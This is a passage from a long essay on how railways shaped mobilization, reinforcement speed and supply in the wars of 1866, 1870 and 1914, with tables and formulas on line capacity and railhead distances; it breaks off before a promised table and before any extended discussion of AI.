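# How railways came to favor defenders in 1914, and what that suggests for AI

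## Railways and armies before August 1914

Railways carried the armies of Europe to the First World War in August 1914 and kept them supplied until 1918. Many of the officers who planned the war expected trains to favor whichever side attacked first, but in the west they helped the defenders. Once the German armies had entered Belgium and France, French commanders could move troops by train behind their own front, while the Germans had to walk from the last working station, with horse-drawn wagons bringing up their food and shells. Scholars of war use the term offense-defense balance for how easy a given technology makes it to take ground or do damage compared with preventing it, and they disagree about how well this can be measured. Artificial intelligence (AI) raises a similar problem, since it may speed up preparation for both attack and defense, and it is not obvious which gains more.

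### How armies used railways

A continental army went to war in two steps. In mobilization, reservists reported to their depots, and peacetime units filled up with men, horses and equipment. In concentration, trains carried the mobilized units to their starting positions near the frontier. Planners counted in army corps, usually of two divisions; a German active corps of 1914 had about 44,600 men and 16,250 horses. Lepage's study of French war transport, *Du plan stratégique au plan de transport* (2012), gives 60 to more than 100 trains for a single French corps. With so many trains, speed mattered less than line capacity, the number of trains a day that a line can carry in one direction. The French war timetable allowed one train every 30 minutes on each main line, or 48 a day, and the staff could raise that to 56.

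The railhead is the last station that supply trains can reach, and everything goes forward from there by road. In the British army, according to 1914-1918-Online's *Transportation and Logistics*, a train of forty wagons brought supplies for two divisions to the railhead each day, and the divisions collected the load themselves. An advancing army moves farther from its railhead unless engineers can open more line behind it.

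A commander's reserves are the troops he has not committed to the front line and can send where he needs them. (The "reserve corps" of 1914 were different. They were units that the armies formed from recalled older soldiers.) How quickly reserves arrive depends a good deal on geometry. A force has interior lines if it can shift troops between threatened sectors by a shorter or faster route than its enemy. On a front that bends in a half circle, the army inside can go straight across from one end to the other, while the army outside has to go around, which is at least 57 percent farther. The outer army is on exterior lines, meaning that its forces approach from separate directions and need longer to help each other. A good railway can give an army interior lines even when its route is no shorter than the enemy's, because its troops travel faster.

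Germany lay between France and Russia, which gave it interior lines between its two likely fronts. According to HistoryNet's history of railways in war, the German staff set aside four double-track lines to connect west and east. Russia's eight main lines radiated from Moscow and St. Petersburg, so they were of little use for moving an army north or south along the frontier.

To exploit interior lines by train along a single front, an army needs a lateral line (in French, a *rocade*), which is a railway running roughly parallel to the front. Commercial networks rarely provided one in the right place. Mitchell's *The Great Train Race* (1992) recounts that in 1842 the French parliament voted, by 255 to 83, for the "Legrand star", a system of straight lines running out from Paris. This layout still constrained the planners of 1914. Lepage finds that the few lateral lines available to them lay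 far from the front, and that the convergence on Paris crowded the ring lines around the capital. France had partly made up for the shortage with works farther east. Around Revigny, near Bar-le-Duc, engineers built tracks that crossed over one another so that three corps could pass in separate streams, east to west and north to south.

### Why trains first seemed to help the attacker

Some of the earliest writers on railways and war saw railways as a means of defense. In 1830 a British regiment traveled 34 miles on the new Liverpool and Manchester line in two hours, a journey that would have taken two days on foot. Three years later the Westphalian industrialist Friedrich Harkort proposed a railway and a telegraph along the right bank of the Rhine, from Mainz to Wesel. He argued that this line, in effect a lateral one, would make a French crossing scarcely possible, because a strong defending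 force could get there first. *The Rise of Rail-Power in War and Conquest 1833-1914* (Pratt, 1915) also describes an 1842 proposal by the Saxon writer Carl Eduard Pönitz for a whole network to protect Germany against France and Russia. Helmuth von Moltke, who would later run the Prussian general staff, the army's planning body, wrote in 1843 that completing the railways was a better use of money for national defense than building new fortresses. Others feared that railways would help an invader, including a German who imagined a hundred thousand Frenchmen arriving "at bird-like speed" one spring morning.

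Moltke's wars seemed to support those who feared that railways would help invaders. In 1866, against Austria, he sent nearly 200,000 men and 55,000 horses by rail to the border of Bohemia. The Prussian lines generally radiated from Berlin, so the troops got off the trains along an arc of about 200 miles. By older rules this was dangerous, since an enemy inside the arc could attack one part of the army before the others could help. Moltke accepted the risk of exterior lines so that he could use several railways at once. His armies marched inward and won within weeks.

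Four years later Prussia went to war with France, and the Prussians were afraid that the French would reach the common frontier first. Thirteen corps moved along nine lines. A commission of officers and civilian officials ran each line, held to a strict timetable and cut back ordinary traffic. According to HistoryNet, the lines carried nearly half a million men, with horses and guns, in 11 days, or roughly 5,000 men a day on each line. *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914*, Derrick's talk for the British National Archives, gives 462,000 Germans on the frontier against 270,000 French.

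A staff officer could easily conclude from this that every day cut from the timetable strengthened the attack. If two armies start concentrating at about the same time, the one that finishes first has more men at the frontier for some days, and it can cross while the other side's units are still on their trains or waiting for orders.

The first of this reading's two weaknesses is its explanation of the French delay. Derrick partly blames a railway system that did not match the German one. But HistoryNet reports that four-fifths of the French network had double track and that the French railways performed as well as the Prussian ones and often better, carrying some 300,000 men in three weeks with two accidents. Mitchell agrees about the track, since the Germans tended to lay single lines, and Pratt calls the supposed perfection of German rail transport in 1870 a fiction of history. The French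 army mishandled the trains. Units were not ready to board, so trains left half empty or with mixed loads. On arrival, commanders had no destination orders waiting, so whole regiments sat in their cars. This evidence weighs against Derrick on the railways and suggests that Prussia's lead came from organization, which other armies could copy.

The other weakness is that 1870 was more a test of which of two would-be attackers could get ready sooner than a contest between an attacker and a defender. The French had meant to invade Germany but could not assemble enough men in time. The opening weeks therefore do not show what a defender with good railways and a competent staff could do against an invader already deep in his country.

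### What happened beyond the last station

In 1866 the Prussians had planned the loading of supplies far better than the unloading. As the campaign went on, freight cars backed up from the railheads, and soldiers at the front had to forage. The problem grew in 1870 as the troops advanced into France and moved farther from their forward depots. Supplies came late, depot staff were slow to sort them, and wagons then had to chase an army that kept moving, so the troops again lived off the country.

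That was an old expedient. *When demigods rode rails* (Van Creveld, 2023) quotes a French veteran of Napoleon's wars who in 1816 listed its drawbacks as desertion, indiscipline and trouble with the population. He thought that large modern armies would have to advance step by step with their supplies secured behind them.

Prussian engineers tried to push the railheads westward. They could repair track that the retreating French had torn up, but fortresses such as Toul and Metz kept important lines under French guns, and building around them was slow. HistoryNet describes the Landau–Nancy line as the only German line into eastern France. Trains took two days to cover its first 18 miles, and one in seven turned back before reaching Nancy. Livestock died in idle boxcars, and ambulance trains returning home faced intolerable delays.

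Prussia still won both wars, which is probably why the 11 days of concentration impressed soldiers more than the months of foraging. An army in 1870 could get by on the food it found in barns. The armies of 1914 were much larger and also needed shells, which they could not get from villages.

### Forty years of building

Between the Franco-Prussian War and 1914, the European rail network nearly tripled, from about 105,000 to 290,000 kilometers, according to *War by train timetable* by the blogger paulham. Derrick gives the same 1914 total, as 180,000 miles. That total is plausible because older statistics on Fordham University's history site show that ten European countries, excluding the Balkans, already had some 258,000 kilometers of line open in 1900. The figures for four of the future belligerents were as follows.

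| Kilometers of line open | 1860 | 1880 | 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,626 | 22,865 | 53,234 |
| Germany | 11,089 | 33,838 | 51,678 |
| France | 9,167 | 23,089 | 38,109 |
| Austria-Hungary | 4,543 | 18,507 | 36,330 |

Russia's rail network grew longer than Germany's, though it covered a much larger territory. French construction slowed from 1,128 kilometers a year in 1880–85 to 322 a year in 1893–1906, according to figures by the historian François Caron that Mitchell cites. The earlier burst came from a late-1870s program under Charles de Freycinet, the minister of public works, which planned nearly 8,000 kilometers of lines that would double as a covert military network.

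The railways' capacity to move armies grew even more than their length. The military historian Martin van Creveld, whom Derrick quotes, puts the record in 1870 at eight trains a day on a single-track line and 12 on a double one, and the figures on the eve of 1914 at 40 and 60, a fivefold gain on both. Sixty was probably the maximum, since the French timetable ran at 48 to 56 trains a day and the German one at 50, with a daily four-hour pause to absorb delays. Russian lines carried far fewer, 14 trains a day on single track and 32 on double by paulham's figures. Lepage gives network totals of 480 military trains a day for France (ten lines at 48 each) and 720 for Germany.

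Armies also had far more men to move. France had just under 500,000 trained men in 1870 and more than four million in 1914, though its population had grown by less than 10 percent (van Creveld, 2023, *The wheel that broke*).

Each general staff saw its neighbors' growing railways as a threat of earlier attack. Lepage reads the minutes of the French high command as showing generals obsessed with new German lines between Trier and Aachen, which led toward Belgium. The generals expected the German active corps to complete their concentration in 11 days and thought France had to at least match that. The Germans had the same worry about Russia. Alfred von Schlieffen, chief of the German general staff until the end of 1905, had assumed Russia could run at most 200 military trains a day. HistoryNet puts the figure for 1914 at 360, after French loans and new construction. At that rate, the Russian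 army would reach the front only three days after the German army.

Speed was also attractive because it promised a short war. *Pre-war Military Planning (Germany)* (Stein 2021) describes a widespread belief in the general staff and the Prussian War Ministry that a war between armies of millions could not last long. The ministry assumed that modern economies were so sensitive that whichever side lost the opening battles would give up. In France, General Bonnal, a leading theorist, predicted in 1906 that the next war would effectively be over within a month. The belief was far from unanimous. Colmar von der Goltz and Wilhelm von Blume, two of the best-known German military writers, expected a long war. Schlieffen's successor, Moltke's nephew of the same name, eventually did too, and he tried to build up long-term stocks until the War Ministry stopped him. But even the doubters wanted the opening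 attack to be as strong and fast as possible, because they thought a long war would be ruinous. Japan's victory over Russia in 1905, which its infantry won by attacking despite very heavy casualties, seemed to confirm that such attacks could succeed.

### The two war plans

Schlieffen set out the German plan in a memorandum of December 1905. The German armies would go around the French fortress belt through Belgium and the Netherlands, destroy the French army southwest of Paris about forty days after mobilization, and then turn against Russia. The younger Moltke left out the Netherlands and strengthened the defense of Alsace-Lorraine, which forced his right wing into a narrow corridor and made the early capture of the Belgian fortress of Liège essential. The advancing armies were to get their supplies by captured railways, with railheads no more than 75 miles behind them. The historian Terence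 Zuber has argued that there was never a Schlieffen Plan in the sense of a fixed design. Stein reports that much of the profession disagrees, though the debate has uncovered new sources.

French planning was defensive through the 1870s and 1880s. For the next two decades it relied on a central mass of troops that would counterattack once the enemy had committed his forces. Plan XVII, of 1913, was offensive in spirit, but *Pre-war Military Planning (France)* (Cosson 2014) describes it as chiefly a plan for concentrating the armies, which left General Joseph Joffre, the commander in chief, wide freedom afterward. Joffre had wanted to attack through Belgium, but in February 1912 the prime minister, Raymond Poincaré, ruled that out for diplomatic reasons and directed him toward Lorraine, or Luxembourg at most. Nearly the whole burden therefore fell on the Est railway, which ran from Paris toward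 the German border. By 1914 the Est had no room for another stream of trains, while the Nord, the network on the Belgian side, still had plenty.

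## How fast an army corps moved by rail and on foot

The Nord's spare capacity in 1914 mattered because one army corps filled more trains than a railway line could carry in a day. Major F. During's *Strategic Movement by Rail in 1914*, abstracted in an American military journal in September 1935, gives about 140 trains for a German active corps, 85 for a reserve corps and 31 for a cavalry division. *Railroads During Mobilization-5*, part of an online history of the German army, gives the same counts and breaks them down by type of car. Both may draw on the same staff records, so their agreement is not strong confirmation.

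| | Trains | Cars for men | Cars for horses | Flat cars for vehicles | All cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active corps | 140 | 1,135 | 2,960 | 1,915 | 6,010 |
| Reserve corps | 85 | 865 | 1,440 | 920 | 3,225 |
| Cavalry division | 31 | 115 | 920 | 140 | 1,175 |

Men took up less than a fifth of an active corps's rail cars and horses took up half. The rest carried guns and wagons. *The tempo of operations in the summer of 1914* (Davie) puts the corps's total at about 2,550 vehicles. Horses and wagons made a corps slow to load because they needed a ramp or a platform, while men could climb into a car almost anywhere.

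### One move, step by step

A move began with an order, which a railway staff had to turn into a timetable. In Germany, according to During, the staff drew up two sets of papers. Movement lists showed the railwaymen which units would use each stretch of line, how many cars they needed and how long they had to load. Movement tables showed commanders which train each unit would take, where it got on and off, and where the horses would stop to drink. The staff had revised the papers for the August 1914 concentration every year in peacetime. When a commander wanted to shift a corps in the middle of a battle, he had no such papers, and his railway staff had to write them in hours.

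The empty cars then had to reach the loading stations, which could be a large operation in itself. In the first days of mobilization the German railways sent 530 locomotives to the districts that needed them. The eastern districts also needed 8,650 more freight cars, which took 173 trains to deliver.

The standard German military train had 110 axles and could carry 600 tons, and an ordinary freight car held 40 men or eight horses, according to *Railroads During Mobilization-4*. One train carried roughly a battalion or a field battery. During writes that each division normally had one loading station, which sent off a train every two hours except for the four-hour daily pause. Each station therefore sent ten trains a day, and a corps of two divisions sent 20, the rate the staff set for most corps. A few corps got 30. At 20 a day, an active corps needed seven days to send off all its trains.

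A double-track line could carry far more than the 20 trains a day that a corps used. The timetable allowed a train every 20 minutes, or 72 a day, which the four-hour pause reduced to 60. During gives 50 a day each way as the general maximum, although 60 troop trains a day crossed the South bridge at Cologne. The staff used the spare capacity to run two corps at once on most lines, and three on a few. On single track, trains had to wait for others coming back, so the timetable allowed only one every 40 minutes.

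The journey was slow by design. Trains averaged 30 kilometers an hour on main lines, because a slow schedule left slack for breakdowns and delays. The railway department began calculating a timetable at 40 kilometers an hour in the autumn of 1913 but did not have it ready for the war. Actual journeys could take much longer than the nominal speed implies. Some units of the II, V and VI Corps, coming from Pomerania and Silesia, spent up to four days aboard. Even 1,000 kilometers at 30 an hour takes less than a day and a half, so these trains must have stood still more than half the time. Austria-Hungary had similar trouble. *The First World War*, a history of the end of the Habsburg monarchy, reports that one army's headquarters took 40 hours from Vienna to the Przemyśl region, three times as long as the peacetime timetable. A journey from Bratislava to Sambir in Galicia took five days. (The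 book adds that a healthy person could have walked it in the same time, which cannot be right, since the towns are more than 450 kilometers apart.)

Unloading, which the Prussians had neglected in 1866, needed as much care as loading. In *Transportation of Troops and Materiel*, Baker (1904) told the American Naval War College that an unloading station needed enough track to hold loaded cars until soldiers could empty them, separate places for troops, baggage and supplies, and an exit at the far end so that trains could leave without turning back through the yard. Otherwise loaded trains would back up along the line. In August 1877, during Russia's war with Turkey, forty loaded trains blocked the single track at Bucharest for days, which Baker says crippled the army for weeks.

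In August 1914, many German units marched 50 kilometers or more from the station to their assembly areas after unloading. At the pace of the 1908 field regulations, 22 kilometers a day, this added more than two days.

### A formula and a 300-kilometer example

Because these steps overlap, their times do not simply add up. While the first trains are traveling, later ones are still loading, so loading and unloading each count only once. The time is approximately

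**reinforcement time = loading + (trains ÷ trains per day) + (distance ÷ speed) + unloading**

Colmar von der Goltz used nearly the same method in *Difficulties of Transport*. He divided the number of trains a corps needed by the number a line could dispatch each day, then added the duration of one journey. He calculated that a corps would take nine and a half to ten days to move 400 miles on double track, assuming only 12 trains a day, the cautious figure that Blume had drawn from the war of 1870. A New Zealand newspaper reprinted the calculation in September 1914.

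Suppose a German active corps has to move 300 kilometers along one double-track line in 1914. By the German figures above, the corps needs 140 trains, the line carries 50 trains a day, and each train travels at 30 kilometers an hour. Loading the first train and unloading the last are assumed to take four hours each.

- Loading takes 4 hours.
- The 140 trains, at 50 a day, take 2.8 days (67 hours) to pass any point on the line.
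- The journey takes 10 hours.
- Unloading takes 4 hours.

The total is 85 hours, or about three and a half days. On foot, at 22 kilometers a day with no rest days, the same corps would need almost 14 days. The railway saves ten days, enough time for an enemy marching at the same pace to cover 220 kilometers.

Nearly four-fifths of the rail time goes to getting all the corps's trains past a given point, so faster trains would have helped little. Running them at 40 kilometers an hour instead of 30 would have saved two and a half hours, while raising line capacity from 50 to 60 trains a day would have saved 11.

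The formula leaves out the wait for empty cars and the march at the far end. If the wait takes half a day and the march a full day (both assumed), the corps needs about five days by rail. Marching also takes longer than the distance divided by the daily pace, because a corps on the road is very long. In *The Nation in Arms* (1887), von der Goltz calculated that the 18 German corps of his time, closed up on a single road, would cover 100 German miles (about 750 kilometers), or some 40 kilometers each. The tail of a corps therefore arrives nearly two days after its head, unless the corps can spread out over several roads. The corrections to the rail and road times roughly cancel, so the gap between them stays at about ten days.

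A commander could use part of a corps before the rest arrived. Von der Goltz counted 24 to 26 trains for an infantry division without its supply columns and roughly 100 for a complete corps, so the fighting troops of two divisions filled about half the trains. If that share still held in 1914, those troops needed some 70 trains and could arrive in a little over two days. Their arrival time depended on the order in which units boarded. In the German concentration, engineers and supply detachments went ahead of the infantry, and the heavier guns and the services came last.

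### Testing the formula on August 1914

The German concentration in the west is a good check on the formula, because the number of trains and the dates are both on record. During gives 13 independent double-track routes, with 660 trains a day among them, for 34 corps. If all 34 had been active corps, they would have needed 4,760 trains, which would take 7.2 days to pass at 660 a day. The main movement began on the evening of 6 August. The fighting troops and the first part of the services had finished unloading by 14 August, about eight days later, and the remaining services arrived by 17 August. The formula is close for the fighting troops but underestimates the time for the whole army, probably in part because the lines also carried supply trains and cavalry.

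On all fronts some 11,100 troop trains carried 3,120,000 men and 860,000 horses. The peacetime plan had also provided for 20,800 mobilization trains, which took reservists, horses and stores to their units. According to During, there was no serious mishap. At Cologne 2,150 trains crossed the four-track North bridge westward between 2 and 18 August, about one every ten minutes. *Railroads During Mobilization-5* ends the same count on 8 August, but that would mean a train every five minutes, so During's date of 18 August must be right.

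This shows what double-track lines could carry after years of staff planning, but it is weaker evidence about moves at short notice, because the main lines had four days to prepare after mobilization began and the railways had stopped most ordinary traffic by then. The attack on Liège is closer to what a commander in trouble would face, because the staff kept the details secret in peacetime and gave the railways only a few hours' notice. The trains still ran, but During describes the operation as technically difficult, and it involved only six reinforced brigades.

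### When marching was quicker

For a short move a corps was better off on the road. Loading and the passing of the trains take the same time whether the corps goes 30 kilometers or 300, and on foot it could already be on its way. The break-even distance is where the two times are equal. With the same assumptions as before, and with all times in days, rail takes

1/3 + 140 ÷ (trains per day) + distance ÷ 720,

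where 720 is the number of kilometers a train covers in a day at 30 an hour. Marching takes distance ÷ 22. Setting the two equal gives

**break-even distance ≈ 22.7 × (1/3 + 140 ÷ trains per day)**

The table applies this to rates that lines really carried or that staffs really used, always for a German active corps of 140 trains.

| Trains a day | Example of this rate | Days to move 300 km | Marching is quicker below |
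|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | German double track at its usual maximum | 3.6 | about 70 km |
| 30 | German corps with priority | 5.4 | about 115 km |
| 20 | Most German corps, August 1914 | 7.8 | about 165 km |
| 14 | Russian single track | 10.8 | about 235 km |
| 12 | Double track in 1870 | 12.4 | about 270 km |

On a line of 1870, the railway would have saved such a corps hardly more than a day over 300 kilometers. On a German line of 1914, a corps with the line's whole capacity saved time by rail on any move longer than about three days' march. Von der Goltz reached a similar result using the older capacities. He thought a complete corps would gain nothing by rail below about 90 miles (145 kilometers) on double track or 140 miles (225 kilometers) on single track. His thresholds are the distances the corps could walk while its trains were departing. They leave out loading and travel time, so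 they slightly overstate the railway's advantage.

The marching pace is reasonable. Davie finds that the German First Army, on the outer edge of the advance into France, covered the 155 kilometers from Liège to Mons in a week, or 22 a day. It kept up about 24 a day for the following week and slowed to 18 as it neared the Marne. Few armies could march faster for long, so the marching pace is unlikely to have made the break-even distances too short.

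German staffs used the growth in line capacity mainly to move more corps at once. At 20 trains a day, a corps in August 1914 took seven days to depart, the same as von der Goltz had estimated for double track a generation earlier, but now two or three corps shared the line. This made sense at the start of a war, when the aim was to have the whole army at the frontier by a fixed date. A defender with a gap to fill would rather give one corps the whole line, which requires more stations. If each station loads one train every two hours, with a four-hour pause each day, it takes five stations to fill a line that carries 50 trains a day, and five more to unload the trains at the other end.

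### Why the map alone does not give interior lines

Long before 1914, French fortress planners held that a defending army should be able to mass at its center or on either wing before the enemy could bring his main effort there. *Plans de concentration de 1871 à 1914* (Marchand, 1926) lists this among the principles that a commission worked out after the defeats of 1815 and that General Séré de Rivières revived in the 1870s. It requires the defender to reinforce faster than the attacker.

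When armies moved on foot, geometry largely settled that comparison. On the half-circle front, the inner army has 300 kilometers to cover from one end to the other, and the outer army has about 471. The extra 171 kilometers take the outer army almost eight days to march, but less than six hours by rail if both armies have equally good railways. If the inner army's only line carries 12 trains a day and the outer army's carries 50, the outer army gets its corps to the far end in 3.8 days and the inner army in 12.4. An army that is central on the map can therefore be on exterior lines in practice.

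Travel time also depends on how many corps move at once. Three active corps sharing one line at 50 trains a day need about nine days to go 300 kilometers, but only three and a half if each has its own line. Moving together slows marching troops less, provided there are enough parallel roads. The scarcity of lateral lines in France therefore limited how many corps Joffre could shift quickly.

In 1914, 43 percent of French lines had double track, compared with 38 percent of German lines and 27 percent of Russian ones, according to paulham. National averages are a poor guide to particular routes, however. Austria-Hungary's four lines toward Serbia could carry 112 trains a day, or 28 a line, according to *The First World War*. The same history puts Russia's capacity at 260 trains a day on five double-track and four single-track lines. HistoryNet's figure is 360, but even that is only 40 a line,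 against 50 in Germany. Russia could add capacity without building whole new railways. 1914-1918-online's *Railways (Russian Empire)* (2014) describes how it raised capacity in the first phase of the war, partly with extra tracks and better junctions.

The supply of empty cars also limits how fast a corps can move. In the 300-kilometer example, a train needs 28 hours to load, travel, unload and return empty. About 60 trains, fewer than half the number needed to carry all 140 loads at once, can therefore sustain 50 departures a day, but only if unloading crews release the cars promptly and the return track is clear. If the cars start 500 kilometers from the loading stations, loading cannot begin for 17 hours.

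Somebody also has to decide which trains go first. Germany had 26 regional line commands, each under an army officer with a senior railway official as his deputy. In wartime they answered to a single director of railways, who had authority over every line of military importance, at home and in occupied territory. In Russia the general staff's transport department controlled only about 30 percent of the network and a third of the wagons in the first part of the war. A train from the interior to the front must often have passed from one administration to another. The United States had even less central control. Baker explained in 1904 that an American quartermaster would normally invite the railroads to bid to move troops. He also warned against letting soldiers run the trains, a job he wanted to leave entirely to skilled railwaymen.

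Central control made plans hard to change, because each timetable coordinated thousands of trains. Porte writes in *Transports ferroviaires et automobiles*, a note for the French defense ministry, that the Germans used railways very skillfully for four years to exploit their central position. But on 1 August 1914, when the Kaiser wanted to send the army east, the younger Moltke told him it could not be done. The general staff had stopped preparing a full eastern deployment in 1913, and Moltke predicted that the army would become a disorganized crowd of armed men without supplies. He was committed to the western plan and may have overstated the difficulty. Still, the staff had no current timetable for such a move and could not have written one overnight.

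To allow more flexible moves after the concentration, the German director of railways began on 11 August to hold back empty trains returning from the frontier, until he had enough to move seven corps. Trains for two corps stood around Karlsruhe and Stuttgart, behind the left wing, on 11 August. Trains for three more were on the middle and lower Rhine by 16 August, and for another two at Münster and Kassel by 21 August. Four forward districts (Cologne, Saarbrücken, Ludwigshafen and Strasbourg) each also kept enough cars for a division and some corps troops, so that the local line commander could start a move without waiting for trains from the rear. All these trains were in Germany, however, and by late August the corps most likely to need them were in Belgium and northern France, marching farther away.

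## Why the German advance outran its railheads

The German corps that marched into Belgium in August 1914 left a very good railway network behind them. Klauser (2016), in *Die regionale Bedeutung der Eisenbahn im Ersten Weltkrieg*, writes that four double-track lines on the German side of the border could shift four corps from one wing of the army to the other in three days. Beyond the border, the armies had to rely on Belgian and French lines, which the defenders damaged as they withdrew. Whenever the railhead fell behind the troops, horse wagons had to carry supplies farther.

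### Blocked tunnels and missing bridges

On the morning of 4 August, the day the invasion began, Belgian troops blew up one end of a railway tunnel near Hombourg, between Aachen and Liège. They also used explosives farther south, and in some tunnels they derailed locomotives. Klauser lists the damage along the eastern border and how long German engineers needed to get past it.

| Place | Damage | Repair |
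|---|---|---|
| Tunnel near Stavelot (507 m) | Explosive charge | Trains running by 8 August |
| Tunnel between Nonceveux and Remouchamps (614 m) | Six locomotives jammed inside | Three days' work |
| Tunnel near Hombourg (134 m) | One end blown up on 4 August | Engineers shored it up and began rebuilding on 18 August |
| Tunnel at Trois-Ponts (335 m) | Partly blown up | 18 days to build a detour; tunnel open again on 26 November |
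| Meuse valley bridges at Namur, Charleville and Monthermé | Destroyed | Still not rebuilt in late 1914 |

The wrecked locomotives were a nuisance, but a small crew could deal with them. In a tunnel at Coo, a squad of 24 men tipped an engine over and slid the broken track aside so that trains could pass. Between Nonceveux and Remouchamps the wreckage was so tangled that men had to climb through the cabs to get from one end to the other. The crew first cut every electric wire, in case the Belgians had left explosives in the walls. Then they cut the tenders loose with torches, lifted the engines with pulleys, put sledges made of rails under the bent axles and hauled the wrecks out by cable.

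At Trois-Ponts, where the tunnel was severely damaged, four construction companies built 1,750 meters of temporary track around it, including a large wooden bridge across the valley. The first trains tested the bridge on 28 August, several days after the German First Army, on the outer edge of the advance, had passed Mons. A demolition party can blow up a tunnel in a few hours if it has prepared the tunnel in advance, so the defenders gained a lot of time for little work wherever they brought down masonry or a bridge. They gained much less by damaging signal boxes, track and telegraph lines, most of which the Germans repaired quickly.

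The German field railways, under Lieutenant Colonel Wilhelm Groener, had 74 construction companies and four labor battalions, about 16,000 men in all, plus hired local laborers. They also needed staff to run trains on the lines they opened. Groener had 4,400 men to operate a Belgian network of about 4,000 kilometers, and Belgian railwaymen mostly refused to work for the invader. The German railways sent about 20,000 more operating staff, but the last of them did not arrive until the end of October. According to the blog Roads to the Great War (2020), barely 15 percent of the Belgian network was working a month after the occupation, although the Germans had drafted in 26,000 workers. On Klauser's figure of 4,000 kilometers for the network, that would be about 600 kilometers of line.

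Cars and locomotives were also scarce. An Allied railwayman told a newspaper during the war that much Belgian rolling stock had gone to France as soon as the Germans entered in force. The Germans therefore had to bring many of their own trains and send them back empty over the same lines. Those lines were poorly suited to German military trains, and Klauser mentions short passing loops, sharp curves, steep gradients, defective switches and poor roadbed. Because the telegraph was down in many places, station staff often could not tell each other which trains were coming. Within a few days, the line from Aachen to Liège had far more traffic than it could handle, and jams and accidents followed.

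Part of this congestion came from the younger Moltke's decision to leave the Netherlands alone. According to Petersen's *The Schlieffen War Plan* (2008), without the Dutch roads and railways north of the Meuse, nearly 600,000 men had to pass through a corridor 12 miles wide, and the four rail lines that met at Liège became indispensable. (Petersen, a U.S. Marine Corps officer, wrote it as a staff-college thesis and took most of his figures from other historians.) The Germans later built a second line to relieve the one from Aachen to Liège. Groener decided on it in December 1914, and although it was only 45 kilometers long, it did not open until February 1917. New construction therefore could not have relieved the bottleneck during the 1914 campaign.

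Trains carrying troops to the right wing took up space on lines that it also needed for food and shells. In early September, according to the second part of Klauser's article, 40 trains a day passed through the junction of Weywertz on their way to Aachen, Liège, Brussels and Mons. He connects them with the transfer of the 7th Cavalry Division from Thionville, but a cavalry division filled only 31 trains, so other units must have been moving too. The XV Corps, coming from Lorraine, caused similar traffic.

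The last obstacle on the direct route was the French fortress of Maubeuge, just inside the border on the main line from Liège and Namur toward Paris. It blocked the line much as Toul and Metz had done in 1870. The German armies marched around it in late August and left a reserve corps to besiege it. The garrison held out until 7 September. Two days later the German right wing began to retreat from the Marne, so it could not use the line during the battle. The siege also kept the reserve corps out of the battle.

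### How far ahead the armies got

Before the war, the German staff had chosen the lines that would follow the advance. Petersen cites van Creveld's finding that the Germans appear to have counted on four lines for the five armies of the right wing. One was to run through Liège, Louvain, Brussels and Cambrai and supply the First Army and the right half of the Second.

Groener set up the first supply routes on 13 August. The Second Army's ran from Bonn via Weywertz, Stavelot and Rivage toward Dinant, passing through the tunnels near Stavelot, at Coo and at Nonceveux. After the general advance began on 18 August, the supply routes moved to the main lines, which ran from Aachen through Liège and then either to Namur or through Brussels to Mons. The First and Second Armies thus came to depend on the crowded stretch between Aachen and Liège.

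The historian David Stahel puts the armies east of Paris 100 kilometers ahead of their railheads by the Battle of the Marne, and Roads to the Great War puts the right wing up to 80 miles ahead, or about 130 kilometers. Davie's reconstruction has the First Army marching 430 kilometers from Liège to the Marne in 20 days. If the railhead followed roughly the same route, it must have advanced 300 to 330 kilometers in that time. The next table uses these numbers to estimate the gap on earlier dates. It assumes that the gap grew at a steady rate, though the railhead actually moved in jumps, whenever a bridge or station reopened.

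| Date | First Army | Kilometers from Liège | Estimated distance to railhead | On the railways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 August | Start of the march from Liège | 0 | Close | Second Army's first supply route three days old |
| 23 August | Mons | 155 | 35–45 km | Trois-Ponts still blocked |
| 30 August | Cantigny, north of Paris | 320 | 70–90 km | Trois-Ponts detour open for two days |
| 5 September | Marne | 430 | 100–130 km | Maubeuge still under siege |
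| 9 September | Retreat begins | about 430 | 100–130 km | Maubeuge in German hands for two days |

The figures for the Marne also apply to the Second Army because it was advancing alongside the First. But it took a different route, so the earlier estimates fit it less well.

On these numbers, the First Army advanced an average of 21 to 22 kilometers a day and the railhead 15 to 16. That was quite a good rate for the railway troops, considering the demolitions, and it suggests that they concentrated on a few trunk lines and left the rest of the Belgian network for later. But a shortfall of five or six kilometers a day adds up to more than 100 in three weeks. For the railhead to keep up, the army would have had to rest about one day in four. Schlieffen's forty-day timetable didn't allow for that, and each day of rest would have given the French another day to bring up troops.

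The planners had expected such a gap and allowed for railheads up to 75 miles (120 kilometers) behind the troops, so the armies on the Marne were close to the planned limit, or perhaps slightly over it. Whether the supply columns could work at that distance can be calculated.

### From the railhead to the battery

An army corps of 1914 needed roughly 300 tons of supplies a day, according to Petersen, who warns that there is little data from the time. Davie (2021), in *The Economics and Logistics of Horse-drawn Armies*, uses figures of 2 kilograms of food a day for each man and 10 kilograms of dry fodder for each horse. At those rates, a German active corps would need about 90 tons of food and 160 tons of fodder, leaving about 50 of the 300 tons for shells, cartridges and everything else. Fodder was by far the largest item, as it had been for every horse-drawn army.

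A single freight train could bring two corps their supplies for a day, and emptying it took about 500 four-horse wagons. The army's transport columns carried the load from the railhead to the corps. Each corps had 34 ammunition columns, six provision columns, seven vehicle columns and two field bakeries, according to Davie's reconstruction. From there shells went to the guns and food to the battalions, which had their own carts and field kitchens. Even without its share of the regiment's machine-gun company, a battalion now had 15 carts and wagons and 48 horses to feed, compared with four wagons and 20 horses in the wars of the elder Moltke.

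Shells were a newer difficulty. According to *Some Thoughts on van Creveld's "Supplying War"*, a 2021 review by Book and Sword, the Prussian army fired only 56 rifle rounds per infantryman and 199 rounds per gun in the war of 1870–71. It had set out with more than that, so it needed hardly any ammunition from home. The quick-firing guns of 1914 needed a continuous supply of shells, and any beyond those an army had brought with it had to come from a train.

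The German supreme command kept central control of the ammunition. Each army had its own depot, but Petersen writes that the supreme command was at times unwilling to release its shrinking stocks. He blames a rigid system run from too far away. The command may have had a better reason, since a headquarters with too few shells for seven armies has to hold some back, but the armies would have been left waiting for ammunition either way.

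### What a wagon column could deliver

A column that takes four days to reach the troops and come back can deliver only once every four days. So the daily amount it brings is

**daily delivery = wagons × load ÷ round-trip days**

A wagon has to carry fodder for its horses unless they find it by the road. If four horses each eat 10 kilograms a day, every day of the round trip takes 40 kilograms off the supplies the wagon can deliver.

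Suppose each wagon carries 1.2 tons, like the British army's standard wagon of 1914, and covers 30 kilometers a day. The table gives the results for the three distances, ignoring rest days and loading time.

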